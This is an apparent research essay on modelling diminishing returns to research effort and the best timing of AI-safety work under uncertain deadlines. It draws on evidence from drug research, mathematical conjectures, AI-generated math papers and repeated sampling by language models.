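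A planner who agrees with them should move the dividing line much closer, and the choice of curve then matters less. If a field grows at 20% a year, its cumulative effort increases only 1.8 times between a deadline one year away and one four years away. The marginal chance at the nearer deadline is 1.3 times as high as at the later one if η = 0.5, 1.8 times if η = 1 and 3.3 times if η = 2, a far smaller spread than in the two-deadline example. The spread would widen again if AI systems supplied much of the effort.

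### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord argues in the 2026 essay that people working on AI risk underrate slow projects, such as founding an organisation, finishing a doctorate or building a research field. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if deadlines were not a concern.

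That calculation assumes the book is worth the same at every deadline after publication. This is true if returns don't diminish, as in the first row of the two-deadline table, or if returns are logarithmic and the book enlarges the field by a lasting percentage. If the book only adds a fixed amount of research five years from now, logarithmic returns reduce its value much more. In the two-deadline example, which has the same one-in-five chance of an early deadline, such a project keeps 17% of its value instead of 80%, so it has to achieve six times as much as a project with immediate results to be equally valuable.

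Ord allowed for part of this. He counted the field's small size as a reason for direct work now, as in the note added to the 2014 essay, and thought that in some cases it matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He also noted that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

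Ord's strongest examples involve growth. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate more to the world's poorest, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. A gain of that size easily outweighs a sixfold penalty. The argument gives little support to slow research that brings nobody else into the field.

Direct work and field-building often overlap more than the two models suggest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that direct work aimed at an early deadline also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if the deadline comes late. But some work for late deadlines loses value if nobody starts it now. The essay gives building an AI safety community in China as an example of work that suits a late deadline, partly because it would take a long time.

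### When one fund supplies all the effort

If a single fund pays for all the work, its own schedule determines how large the total will be at each date. Suppose that its money earns r a year, the deadline has a constant yearly chance δ, and money left at the deadline is worth nothing. A dollar held until year t buys e^(rt) units of work, so it is worth e^(rt)V(t). On the best schedule no dollar would do more good in another year, so this product has to be the same in every year in which the fund spends. V(t) must therefore fall at rate r. Since the probability of the deadline, seen from today, already falls at rate δ, the marginal chance has to fall at r − δ, and so

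growth rate of cumulative effort = (r − δ)/η

This example assumes r = 5%, δ = 2%, no earlier work on the problem and no limit on how fast the fund can spend. Under logarithmic returns, the fund should spend 40% of its money at once and 2% of the remainder each year. If η = 2, it should spend 70% at once and 3.5% of the remainder each year.

If η = 0.5, cumulative effort would have to grow at 6% a year, which is faster than the fund's money grows. The fund can manage that only by starting small and stopping when cumulative effort reaches the greatest possible difficulty. If the greatest possible difficulty is 100 times the effort the fund could buy today, the fund should spend about 6.5% of its money at once. Faster diminishing returns again favour earlier effort, this time because the first stretch of work is much more valuable than the rest.

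Dickens (2021) built a model of this kind in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* to test the intuition that a nearer deadline calls for faster spending. In the model, all donors to AI safety act as one fund and decide once a decade how much to spend. The amount of research needed to make AGI safe and the date of AGI both have log-normal distributions. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everybody dies. Otherwise, the value of the outcome is the logarithm of the money left over.

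As expected, the best time to spend in the model is earlier when the median date is sooner. With a median date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. With a median 100 years away, it is zero for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

Some of this doesn't depend on the returns curve. If AGI is very unlikely this decade, waiting until the next one carries almost no risk of missing the deadline and earns ten years of interest. Spending rates are also low partly because the model assigns value to leftover money. An earlier version only minimised the chance of extinction, and its optimal spending was much higher each decade. When investment returns were low and the deadline near, the best plan was to spend all the remaining money at once, usually in or just before the decade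 of greatest risk. A commenter thought the earlier version more sensible for altruists, because leftover money matters very little compared with survival. Dickens replied that he preferred the new version because it reached the same conclusion even when money had another use.

The returns curve probably matters more in a variant of the model that uses people's time instead of money, which Dickens worked out in the comments. The field starts with 1% of the labour it is likely to need, and labour spent on recruiting and training grows at 20% a year. With a median date of 2050, the best plan in this model is to spend all labour on recruiting and training until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour on research.

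A log-normal belief about how much research the problem needs, with a median 100 times the total done so far, gives increasing returns at the present total if its standard deviation is less than a factor of about nine, and slowly diminishing returns otherwise. Either would favour building up resources before doing research. Under logarithmic returns, the formula for a single fund suggests starting with some research. If resources grow 20% a year and the deadline has a constant 2% yearly chance of arriving, which puts the median deadline 35 years away, the formula implies that a tenth of the resources should go to research at once if nobody has worked on the problem before. The comparison is loose because Dickens's log-normal distribution for the date of AGI makes it less likely in the first few years than a constant risk does, which also favours waiting.

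### Spending that stops on success

The models so far count the whole cost of planned work, even if somebody solves the problem before the work begins. A company developing a product would stop and keep the unspent money. Kamien and Schwartz studied that case in 1971, three years before they added a rival. They found that when a firm has to finish by a fixed date, its planned spending rises if the hazard never falls.

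Part of that result comes from the fixed end date. Grossman and Shapiro found that with a constant hazard and no end date, the best rate of spending is constant, because each failure leaves the firm in the same position as before. In the 1971 model, spending rises even with a constant hazard, because the prize vanishes at the end date.

Aldrich and Morton extended the theory in *Optimal Funding Paths for a Class of Risky R&D Projects* (1975). Mehrez quotes their summary in *Development and marketing strategies for a class of R and D projects* (1983). Without a deadline, spending rises if the hazard rises throughout, and falls if the hazard falls throughout. If the hazard has a peak or a trough, spending reaches its own peak or trough before the hazard does. A firm that stops a project with a falling hazard should never restart it.

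Spending turns before the hazard does because it follows the value of continuing, which depends on future hazards. In the box model with difficulty between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the hazard falls until total effort reaches about 37,000 researcher-years. But the expected remaining work, given failure so far, rises from about 11,000 researcher-years at the start to about 30,000 when total effort is 17,000, and then falls. A firm with this belief would slow down as failures accumulated and speed up again well before the hazard began to rise, unless it had already given up.

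With a Pareto belief, the hazard is α/z at every total effort z, so it never rises again. Under Grossman and Shapiro's rule, a firm abandons a project when the reward multiplied by the hazard falls below the lowest cost of a unit of effort. If success is worth $10 billion and a researcher-year costs $200,000, a firm with α = 1 would give up after 50,000 researcher-years, and one with α = 0.145 after about 7,000. A box and a Pareto belief that give the next researcher-year the same chance of success can therefore lead to quite different plans for a long project.

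Evidence on how firms spend doesn't identify the curve. Lichtenberg found that investment in research projects tends to rise as they near completion. Grossman and Shapiro's model predicts this rise whether or not the firm knows the difficulty from the start.

A possible rival doesn't always hurry the firm either. Kamien and Schwartz compared two firms that were identical except that only one expected rivals, and plotted each firm's spending against its cumulative effort. If the lines cross, the firm that expects rivals spends less before the crossing and more after it. They could not show whether the lines cross. A rival lowers the expected reward, which can make the project less attractive. A catastrophe that would arrive at the deadline has no such effect on safety research, since preventing it is the purpose of the work.

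If a safety funder's money has other uses, spending planned for a late date costs nothing when somebody has already solved the problem, so its expected cost is its face value times 1 − F(z). Dividing the marginal chance of success by 1 − F(z) gives the hazard, which is the marginal chance per researcher-year the funder expects to pay for. In the same box, a researcher-year at a total of 100 has 100 times the marginal chance of one at 10,000, but only 33 times the hazard. A funder who can redirect money after a success should therefore plan somewhat more late work than one whose money is committed, and the difference grows with the chance that the field will have succeeded by then.

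## What research fields and solved problems show

The arguments for each curve have so far rested mostly on what a planner believes about difficulty. The logarithmic rule would gain support if the difficulties of real research problems were spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten, or if progress in real fields grew with the logarithm of effort. A single problem can't establish either, because it has only one difficulty, which nobody knows until someone solves it. A whole field or a large collection of problems can provide some evidence.

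### From one problem to a field

Cotton-Barratt also proposed a *law of logarithmic returns* for whole fields. In an area with many dissimilar problems, total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, except near the beginning and the end. A historian could check this law because it describes actual as well as expected returns, unlike the curve for a single problem, which describes only expected returns and can't be plotted afterwards.

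The law requires three assumptions. The problems' difficulties must be spread smoothly across several powers of ten. Harder problems must be, on average, neither more nor less valuable than easier ones. No single discovery can be worth far more than the next best, or most of the field's progress would come in one jump.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take about 10, and ten that take about 100, and that all thirty are equally valuable. The three groups then take about 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years respectively. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in effort achieves about as much as the last.

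Researchers who knew each problem's benefit as well as the effort it required would start with the problems that offered the most benefit per unit of effort. As long as benefits vary much less than the effort required, these ratios also range over several powers of ten, and the same argument applies, though the logarithmic stretch may begin and end at different totals. Researchers who knew nothing about either would have to work on every problem equally. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expected their results to lie between those of perfect and naive selection.

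The earlier spreadsheet example shows how much the order matters. Each of its 100 equally valuable problems is 1.05 times as hard as the last, so the difficulties run from 1 to about 125, and solving all of them takes about 2,610 units of effort.

| Total effort (units) | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 21 |
| 500 | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
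| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

If researchers work on the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort solves 13 or 14 more, which is very close to logarithmic returns. If they work on all the unsolved problems in parallel, successive doublings solve 17, 20 and 23 more. These gains grow because each new unit of effort is split among fewer unsolved problems, with 42 left at 1,000 units but only 19 at 2,000.

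With 200 problems, the hardest has a difficulty of about 16,000, and the field has solved only about a quarter of the problems after 2,000 units of effort. The number of problems sharing the effort hardly changes between 1,000 and 2,000 units, which is why returns in the larger example were so close to logarithmic.

Assumptions about the mix of problems matter more than the order in which researchers solve them. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains twice as many problems as the range below it, solving the easiest first gives a curvature η of about 0.77. If each contains half as many, η is about 1.4. If every range contains the same number of problems but problems ten times harder are worth twice as much, η is about 0.7. The law therefore depends on the spread of difficulties as much as it does in the single-problem argument, but here the spread is a fact about the field rather than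 a belief.

Evidence about a field also applies only indirectly to a single problem. If a problem is equally likely to be any of those in a field, the chance that researchers have solved it equals the share of the field's problems they have solved. Logarithmic returns in the field would then justify a log-uniform prior for that problem. But the problem that determines whether AI is safe may be unusual, and it may be worth more than all the others combined. Cotton-Barratt recommended returning to the single-problem model in such cases.

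The law's name appeared earlier in *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009), a chapter in a reader on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Rescher held that, across science as a whole, the number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of cumulative resources. A science on a flat budget would then make as many such findings in its second decade as in its third and fourth together. To keep making them at a steady rate, it would need its cumulative resources to keep growing by a constant percentage. The law is hard to test because somebody has to decide which findings are first-rate.

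### Why search can produce logarithmic returns

Evenly spread difficulties would be less surprising if there were a mechanism behind them, and random search is one candidate. Suppose each unit of effort produces one idea of random quality X, and the field keeps the best of N. Let M(t) be the average of e^(tX), and suppose it is finite for some positive t, which rules out distributions with heavy upper tails. Then

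average quality of the best of N ≤ (ln N + ln M(t)) / t

The best idea is one of the N, so e^(t × best) can't exceed the sum of e^(tX) over all of them, whose average is N × M(t). The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so e^(t × average best) is at most N × M(t). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the bound.

The best of N thin-tailed draws therefore improves at most as fast as ln N. An exponential distribution comes close to this limit. On average, the best of 10 ideas is 2.9 times as good as the mean, the best of 100 is 5.2 times as good, and the best of 1,000 is 7.5 times as good. Under a bell curve, the quality of the best idea grows as the square root of ln N. With a Pareto tail, the bound doesn't apply, and the best idea improves as a power of N.

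These results concern the quality of the best idea, whereas a returns curve gives the chance of success. If an idea solves the problem when its quality passes some threshold, and every threshold in a certain range is equally likely, the chance of success rises linearly with the best quality found. Exponential draws then give logarithmic returns, and the bell curve gives an η slightly above 1, about 1.05 after 10,000 ideas. A Pareto tail with exponent 2 gives an η of 0.5.

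Searching through sequences of choices has a similar effect. If a proof needs k correct steps with ten options at each, a blind search may have to try 10^k sequences. Someone who thinks k is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 therefore thinks the maximum number of attempts is equally likely to be 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. If researchers can rule out seven of the ten options at every step, the five-step proof takes at most 243 attempts instead of 100,000. Returns are still roughly logarithmic, but each doubling of effort adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of finding the proof instead of 6.

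These models explain how difficulties could range over many powers of ten, but part of their conclusion comes from assuming that different thresholds, or different numbers of steps, are equally likely. If a planner thought a five-step proof much more likely than a one-step proof, the same search would give returns that diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

### Progress in levels and in percentages

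Cotton-Barratt's *Part 4* (2015), a companion post on real cases, cited drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research as support for the law. One difficulty with such data is that the result can depend on how progress is measured. In an experience curve, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the first unit costs $100 and the percentage is 20, the first three doublings save $20, $16 and $12.80. Progress is logarithmic when measured in percentages, but returns in dollars diminish faster, with an η of about 1.3. The effort that experience curves track is also mostly production, not research.

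The same choice of units affects the best-known evidence that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided each technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and found that this ratio had fallen in nearly every case they examined. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

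Let A be the level of a technology and S the number of researchers. A simple model of their finding is that growth per researcher falls as the technology improves:

A′(t)/A = αS A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvement gets harder. Each researcher adds one researcher-year per year, so z′(t) = S. Dividing by S gives the progress per researcher-year, dA/dz = αA^(1−β). If A is 1 when z is 0, the solution is

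A = (1 + αβz)^(1/β)

and therefore

ln A = ln(1 + αβz) / β

Once z is large, each doubling of cumulative effort adds the same amount to ln A, so the level of technology, A, is a power of cumulative effort. The exponent can be large or small.

Their estimates of β were about 3 for the US economy and about 0.2 for computer chips. Doubling cumulative effort therefore multiplies the level of technology by about 1.25 for the economy and by 32 for chips. Measured by the level of technology, η is about 0.7 for the economy and −4 for chips, so chip research has had strongly increasing returns. In both cases, ideas got harder to find in the sense that each percentage improvement took more work.

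To apply this to AI safety, a planner would need to know how much safety technology is enough. If every doubling of the required level is equally likely within some range, the chance of success is logarithmic in effort z for any β. If every absolute level is equally likely, the chance grows as z^(1/β), and returns follow the same pattern as in the economy or chips. Growth data can help estimate β, but not the required level.

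### Drug research and the problem of counting effort

Drug research seems to fit the logarithmic law best. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to the OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* describes the same trend as a halving roughly every nine years.

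Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year over most of that period, so the fall came from rising spending. If cumulative spending also doubled every nine years, returns were logarithmic, because each doubling added the same number of new drugs, about 225 (nine years at 25 a year).

But any steady output plotted against any exponentially growing input gives the same curve, even if the extra input did nothing. The OECD essay offers several causes besides the exhaustion of easy discoveries. When patents expire, drugs become cheap without becoming less effective, and a new drug has to beat them. This drives companies towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory models are poor predictors of what will work in people. Researchers have also given up some productive methods, such as the loosely restricted experiments that doctors ran on patients in the 1950s and 1960s. There still seem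 to be plenty of untried compounds and biological targets. Safety research doesn't have to compete with cheap generic drugs, so the part of the trend caused by that competition would not carry over.

The years since 2010 fit the logarithmic curve less well. Approvals have roughly doubled, and drugs per dollar have risen modestly. On that curve, drugs per dollar would have kept falling as spending grew. The OECD essay attributes the change partly to genetic methods that match drugs to small groups of patients with rare diseases. The average new drug therefore has fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals overstates the improvement.

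Measures of research effort may also be inaccurate. Bloom and colleagues also compared health gains with the number of clinical trials, and The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* presents falling years of life saved per trial as a sign of steeply diminishing returns. But *Distilling Data from Large Language Models* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024) found that the keyword searches behind such counts pick up many papers that only discuss trials, such as literature reviews. Durvasula and colleagues trained language models to recognise reports of actual trials from abstracts, with false positive and false negative rates below 5%, and identified about 150,000 from 2010 to 2022.

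The number of trials per year was flat. Other medical research that cites trials had doubled, largely because of growth in China and in the number of reviews, and the older methods had counted some of it as trials. With flat trial numbers and twice as many approvals, each trial is associated with more new drugs than before, whereas the uncorrected counts suggested steeply falling returns. Durvasula and colleagues conclude that there is little rigorous evidence of falling productivity in the recent period. Their data don't cover the years before 2010, when most of the hundredfold fall took place.

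### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are closer to the single-problem model, since each has a definite answer. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports the results after a 2020 update. The analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that accounts for conjectures that are still open. The share of conjectures still open fell almost exactly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years.

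An exponential curve in time means a constant chance of resolution per year. What it means for effort depends on how much work mathematicians did each year. If that amount was constant, the curve is also exponential in effort, like the one Jones assumed for AI risk, and it is far from logarithmic. If relevant effort grew by a constant percentage g, the share still open after z units is a power law, with

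α = ln 2 / (117g)

Growth of 2% a year gives an α of about 0.30 and an η of 1.3. Growth of 5% gives an η of about 1.1. The same durations can therefore fit nearly logarithmic returns or returns that diminish much faster. In the earlier example with deadlines in 5 and 20 years, postponed work has to be 6 times as productive under logarithmic returns, but 13 times as productive if η is 1.3.

The constant rate is a little surprising. If conjectures differed greatly in difficulty and attracted steady effort, the easy ones would be solved first and the rate would fall. The conjectures may be similar in difficulty, or growing effort may have offset the rising difficulty of those that remain. The list may also omit the easiest conjectures, because a conjecture proved within a week rarely gets a Wikipedia page.

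Bergal lists further biases. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and very hard ones may become famous because they are hard. There are also few data points at the longest durations. Even without these problems, the half-life would be of little use for predicting the future, because AI has greatly changed how much mathematical work can be done in a year.

### Four thousand problems at one level of effort

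In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted and fully solved about 6%.

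The October release is much better evidence than a list of successes because it gives the total number of problems attempted. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results in August and gave the cost of finding the solutions. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without reaching a solution. Ten successes in ten attempts would imply a very different returns curve from ten in a thousand.

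The run still gives little information about the slope, because most of it was at roughly one level of effort, which gives one point on the curve. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. There were exceptions, including a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which Leech and colleagues think took far more computing power.

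The 6% of problems fully solved is a single data point, and many curves could fit it. The table starts from that point and shows what would happen with more effort under five assumptions.

| Assumption | Solved with twice the effort | Solved with 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't solve any of the others | 6% | 6% |
| Logarithmic returns, starting from a thousandth of the effort | 7% | 12% |
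| Power law with β = 0.155 | 7% | 18% |
| Logarithmic returns, starting from half the effort | 12% | 66% |
| Every problem has the same chance per unit of effort | 12% | 100% |

Two of these curves are logarithmic, yet their values in the last column differ by a factor of more than five. To tell the curves apart, OpenAI would have to publish how much effort the model needed for each problem it solved and how much it spent on each one it failed to solve. A Kaplan–Meier curve could then show the share of problems still unsolved against computing power instead of years.

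Even that curve would show only how difficult the problems were for this model, after whatever human work came before. Mathematicians had spent very different amounts of effort on the 4,000 problems, and the model could draw on much of what they had published, so the three hours of computing were only the last part of the cumulative effort. A problem's difficulty for a model may also differ greatly from its difficulty for a person. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in August that there was no crisp account of which problems language models are good at (Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). The model's successes weren't confined to searches for counterexamples, which made up only 78 of the 372 results in the October release.

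The release does provide evidence about one assumption of the law for fields, that valuable problems are no harder than others. Leech and colleagues note that the results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. That is 18%, twice the overall rate, and the rate is higher if the model didn't attempt all 500. Important problems were apparently no harder for the model than others, unless OpenAI put extra effort into them.

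### Repeated attempts by language models

Language models can attempt the same problem thousands of times, so researchers can measure a full returns curve for them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used data on seven small, now old models from the Pythia family. Each model had made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 competition questions from the MATH dataset.

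If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on any one attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, and the data for individual problems showed that pattern. Averaged over all the problems, the success rate followed a different curve:

F(k) = e^(−ak^(−b))

When most of the problems are solved, the share still unsolved is close to ak^(−b), a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this happens only if the number of problems with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small. The share follows a power law because some problems have very low success rates and remain unsolved long after the others. Fallenstein and Mennen's third argument for the Pareto model uses the same mathematics, but applies it to the spread in one person's beliefs about one problem rather than to a measured spread across many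 problems.

The exponent b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The table shows the share of problems solved, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Attempts per problem | Smallest model (70 million parameters) | Largest model (12 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 100 | 4% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 87% |

For the largest model, the three tenfold increases in attempts add 30, 25 and 15 percentage points. Its curvature rises from about 0.7 at 10 attempts to 1.3 at 10,000, so logarithmic returns are a fair approximation over the middle of the range. For the smallest model, the gains are 3, 8 and 14 percentage points, and returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically throughout. Both models attempted the same questions, so the curvature depends on how strong the solver is relative to the problems, and a field may move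 along the curve as its tools improve.

The spread of difficulties is close to what the logarithmic argument requires. On the fitted curves for all seven models, no tenfold range of difficulty contains more than about 30% of the problems, the limit in Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance. Someone who knew only that a question came from this set and had one of these models to solve it would be about as unsure of its difficulty as the test requires.

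This result depends on how success rates vary across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if every problem had the same success rate, the average would fall exponentially too. They also consider success rates spread evenly on a log scale between a minimum and a maximum, which is the counterpart of the box model. Suppose the rates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts then solves about 25% of the problems, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 solves another 24%. Well beyond 100,000 attempts, though, the share still unsolved falls exponentially, because no problem has a success rate below 1 in 100,000.

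The data are weakest for the hardest problems. If a model's success rate is far below 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts will probably all fail, and they won't show whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates they can measure and use the number of complete failures to constrain its tail. A planner worried that a safety problem might be extremely hard needs the part of the curve that this fit estimates without direct measurements.

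Independent attempts also differ from research because each one starts afresh, while researchers can learn from a failed approach or build on a partial result. If learning makes later work more productive, the hazard for a given problem rises with effort instead of staying constant. The average over many problems could still be close to logarithmic, but the exponents from repeated sampling would not apply to research.

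### From solved problems to a safety problem

The bias from leaving out unsolved problems, mentioned earlier for the Pareto model, can be large. A problem of difficulty D appears in a record of solved problems only if somebody put at least D units of effort into it. Suppose problems attract effort independently of their difficulty, and the share that ever receive at least z units falls as z^(−c). Then the curvature estimated from solved problems is η + c. If half as many problems receive ten times as much effort, c is about 0.3, and a class of problems with exactly logarithmic returns (η = 1) will appear to have an η of about 1.3.

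Including the failures corrects this, provided that somebody recorded how much effort went into each. It doesn't show how common difficulties are above the largest amount of effort anybody has spent. Suppose two classes of problems are identical up to 10,000 researcher-years, but the remaining problems would take between 10,000 and 100,000 in one class and have no solution in the other. A record that stops at 10,000 would look the same for both. This matters less for timing than it might seem, because comparisons between dates depend on the relative frequency of difficulties within the range of total effort the field will reach. A good record of solved and unsolved problems could provide that if safety problems were like the ones in the record.

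Solved mathematical problems may be a poor guide to AI safety problems. Competition organisers choose questions that they can already answer, and mathematicians tend to publicise conjectures that seem both interesting and approachable. Safety problems get attention because of the damage they could do, whether or not they look soluble. The mathematical cases also have a reliable test of success, such as an answer key or a proof checker. In AI safety, researchers may not be able to tell whether a method works until they use it on a dangerous system, so a field could have spent D without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it had.

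The most relevant record would be a list of well-defined subproblems in safety research, including abandoned ones, that people wrote down before working on them. It would give the effort spent on each and whether any solution survived later tests. Even a few dozen entries, with efforts ranging from a researcher-week to a hundred researcher-years, could show whether each tenfold range of effort contains a similar share of the solutions.

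## Whether later AI labour shrinks the value of earlier work

AI systems already do some of the work that counts towards a field's cumulative effort, and they may do nearly all of it in the last years before the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, early human research could then lose almost all of its value or none of it, depending on how human and AI effort combine.

A short forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two models. In the additive model, AI alignment (getting AI systems to have the right goals) takes a certain amount of research, and it makes no difference whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, AI systems do most of the research while people direct and judge it, so AI labour achieves more when people understand the problem better.

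The box model turns this into algebra. Let H be human effort by the deadline and A be AI effort, both in researcher-years, and let k = 1/ln(y/x). If the two add, cumulative effort is H + A, and one more human researcher-year raises the chance of success by

k / (H + A)

If they multiply, cumulative effort is cHA, where c is a constant that sets the units. The logarithm then splits into ln c + ln H + ln A. Only ln H depends on human effort, so one more human researcher-year is worth

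k / H

however much AI labour there is. Taken literally, this model implies that nobody makes progress without AI, so it can only describe a period in which AI systems do much of the research.

Suppose human effort H is 10,000 researcher-years and AI effort A is equivalent to 1,000,000. A human researcher-year is worth k/1,010,000 if the two kinds of effort add and k/10,000 if they multiply, which is about a hundred times as much. If difficulty lies between 100 and 100 million researcher-years, k is about 0.072. An extra hundred researcher-years of early work then raises the chance of success by 0.07 percentage points in the multiplicative model and 0.0007 in the additive one.

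A million AI researcher-years is a large but achievable amount of labour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran AI agents on a safety problem for about $22 an hour. At that price, a million researcher-years of 2,000 hours each would cost about $44 billion.

The value of early work can also fall between these two cases. If cumulative effort rises by s% when human effort rises by 1%, a human researcher-year is worth ks/H. In the example, s is about 0.01 in the additive model and 1 in the multiplicative model. If s is 0.1, early work is worth ten times as much as in the additive model and a tenth as much as in the multiplicative one.

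### When returns aren't logarithmic

Only logarithmic returns make A drop out of the multiplicative model. If the marginal chance is proportional to z^(−η), a human researcher-year in that model is worth an amount proportional to

H^(−η) A^(1−η)

Early work here acts like the field-building discussed earlier, so more AI labour makes it more valuable if η is below 1 and less valuable if η is above 1. The table shows how the value of a human researcher-year changes when AI effort rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years and human effort stays at 10,000.

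| Curvature | If effort adds | If effort multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | Falls 7-fold | Rises 10-fold |
| η = 1 | Falls 50-fold | Stays the same |
| η = 2 | Falls 2,550-fold | Falls 100-fold |

If beliefs about the problem's difficulty follow a bell curve, AI labour in the multiplicative model makes early work more valuable until the total reaches the most likely difficulty, and less valuable after that. Someone who thinks the problem is very hard has the most reason to prepare for AI labour, but only if preparing multiplies what that labour achieves.

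### Arguments for waiting and for starting

The argument for waiting is that AI systems will do most of the useful work shortly before the deadline, so human research done now will be a tiny part of the total. According to the post on the two models, several research agendas focused on safely getting useful work out of future AI systems reflect this view. The post also attributes a similar assumption to calls to pause AI development, since a temporary pause helps most if research will go faster later. People can also postpone engineering-heavy work if AI systems will soon write and run experiments cheaply.

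*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for starting now because even a very incomplete research agenda can direct later AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement. This could justify work on theory that people alone would need decades to finish. Some work also has to happen in sequence, as Ord's point about serial depth implies. One commenter gave the example of ageing research, where much of the work is collecting data on very slow processes. A later increase in AI labour can't produce twenty years of measurements in a month, though it can help analyse measurements that people have already collected.

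Replies to that essay argued that an unfinished agenda achieves nothing unless somebody later spends computing power on it, so its supporters may need to persuade the leaders of AI companies to do so. They also argued that a mistaken agenda could do harm by entrenching bad ideas. One critic guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, which corresponds to s = 0.1 in the worked example.

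If early work matters because it directs AI labour, it must be done before that labour takes place. A research question written a month before the deadline can't guide AI work done over the previous two years. Nearsightedness is still a reason not to write the question too soon, so the best time may be shortly before AI systems take over most of the research.

Early work can keep much of its value even in the additive model, because AI labour may not arrive in time. Dangerous AI might come before AI that is good at safety research, or developers might not trust their systems enough to use the results. If there is a 10% chance that A is zero, the expected value of a human researcher-year in the example is

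k × (0.1/10,000 + 0.9/1,010,000)

If there is a one-in-ten chance that AI labour never arrives, early work is worth 11 times as much as when the AI labour is certain to arrive. Nearly all of that value comes from the case where people have to do the work themselves. A planner who accepts the additive model should therefore choose early projects that would help if AI labour never became available.

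Other early work makes more AI labour usable, for instance by finding ways to check the output of systems that people don't fully trust. A commenter on the two models preferred this work to becoming an expert supervisor, and didn't expect expert supervision to remain a bottleneck for long. The value of such work is nearly the same in both models, since doubling usable AI labour from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 researcher-years adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success in each.

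### AI effort in human units

Adding human and AI effort requires an exchange rate between them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured one for designing and interpreting experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks with clear scores. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best human attempt was the standard for judging the model.

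Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The figure of 2.3 is a ratio between the experimental time that a model and a person need to reach the same score, not a number of researcher-years. This ratio often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude. It is relevant to serial depth because the experiments ran one after another. A researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments can finish a chain of dependent steps sooner, though no faster than the experiments allow.

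The clear scores probably helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. Four tasks are too few to establish a drop of that size. The experts also had the scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions.

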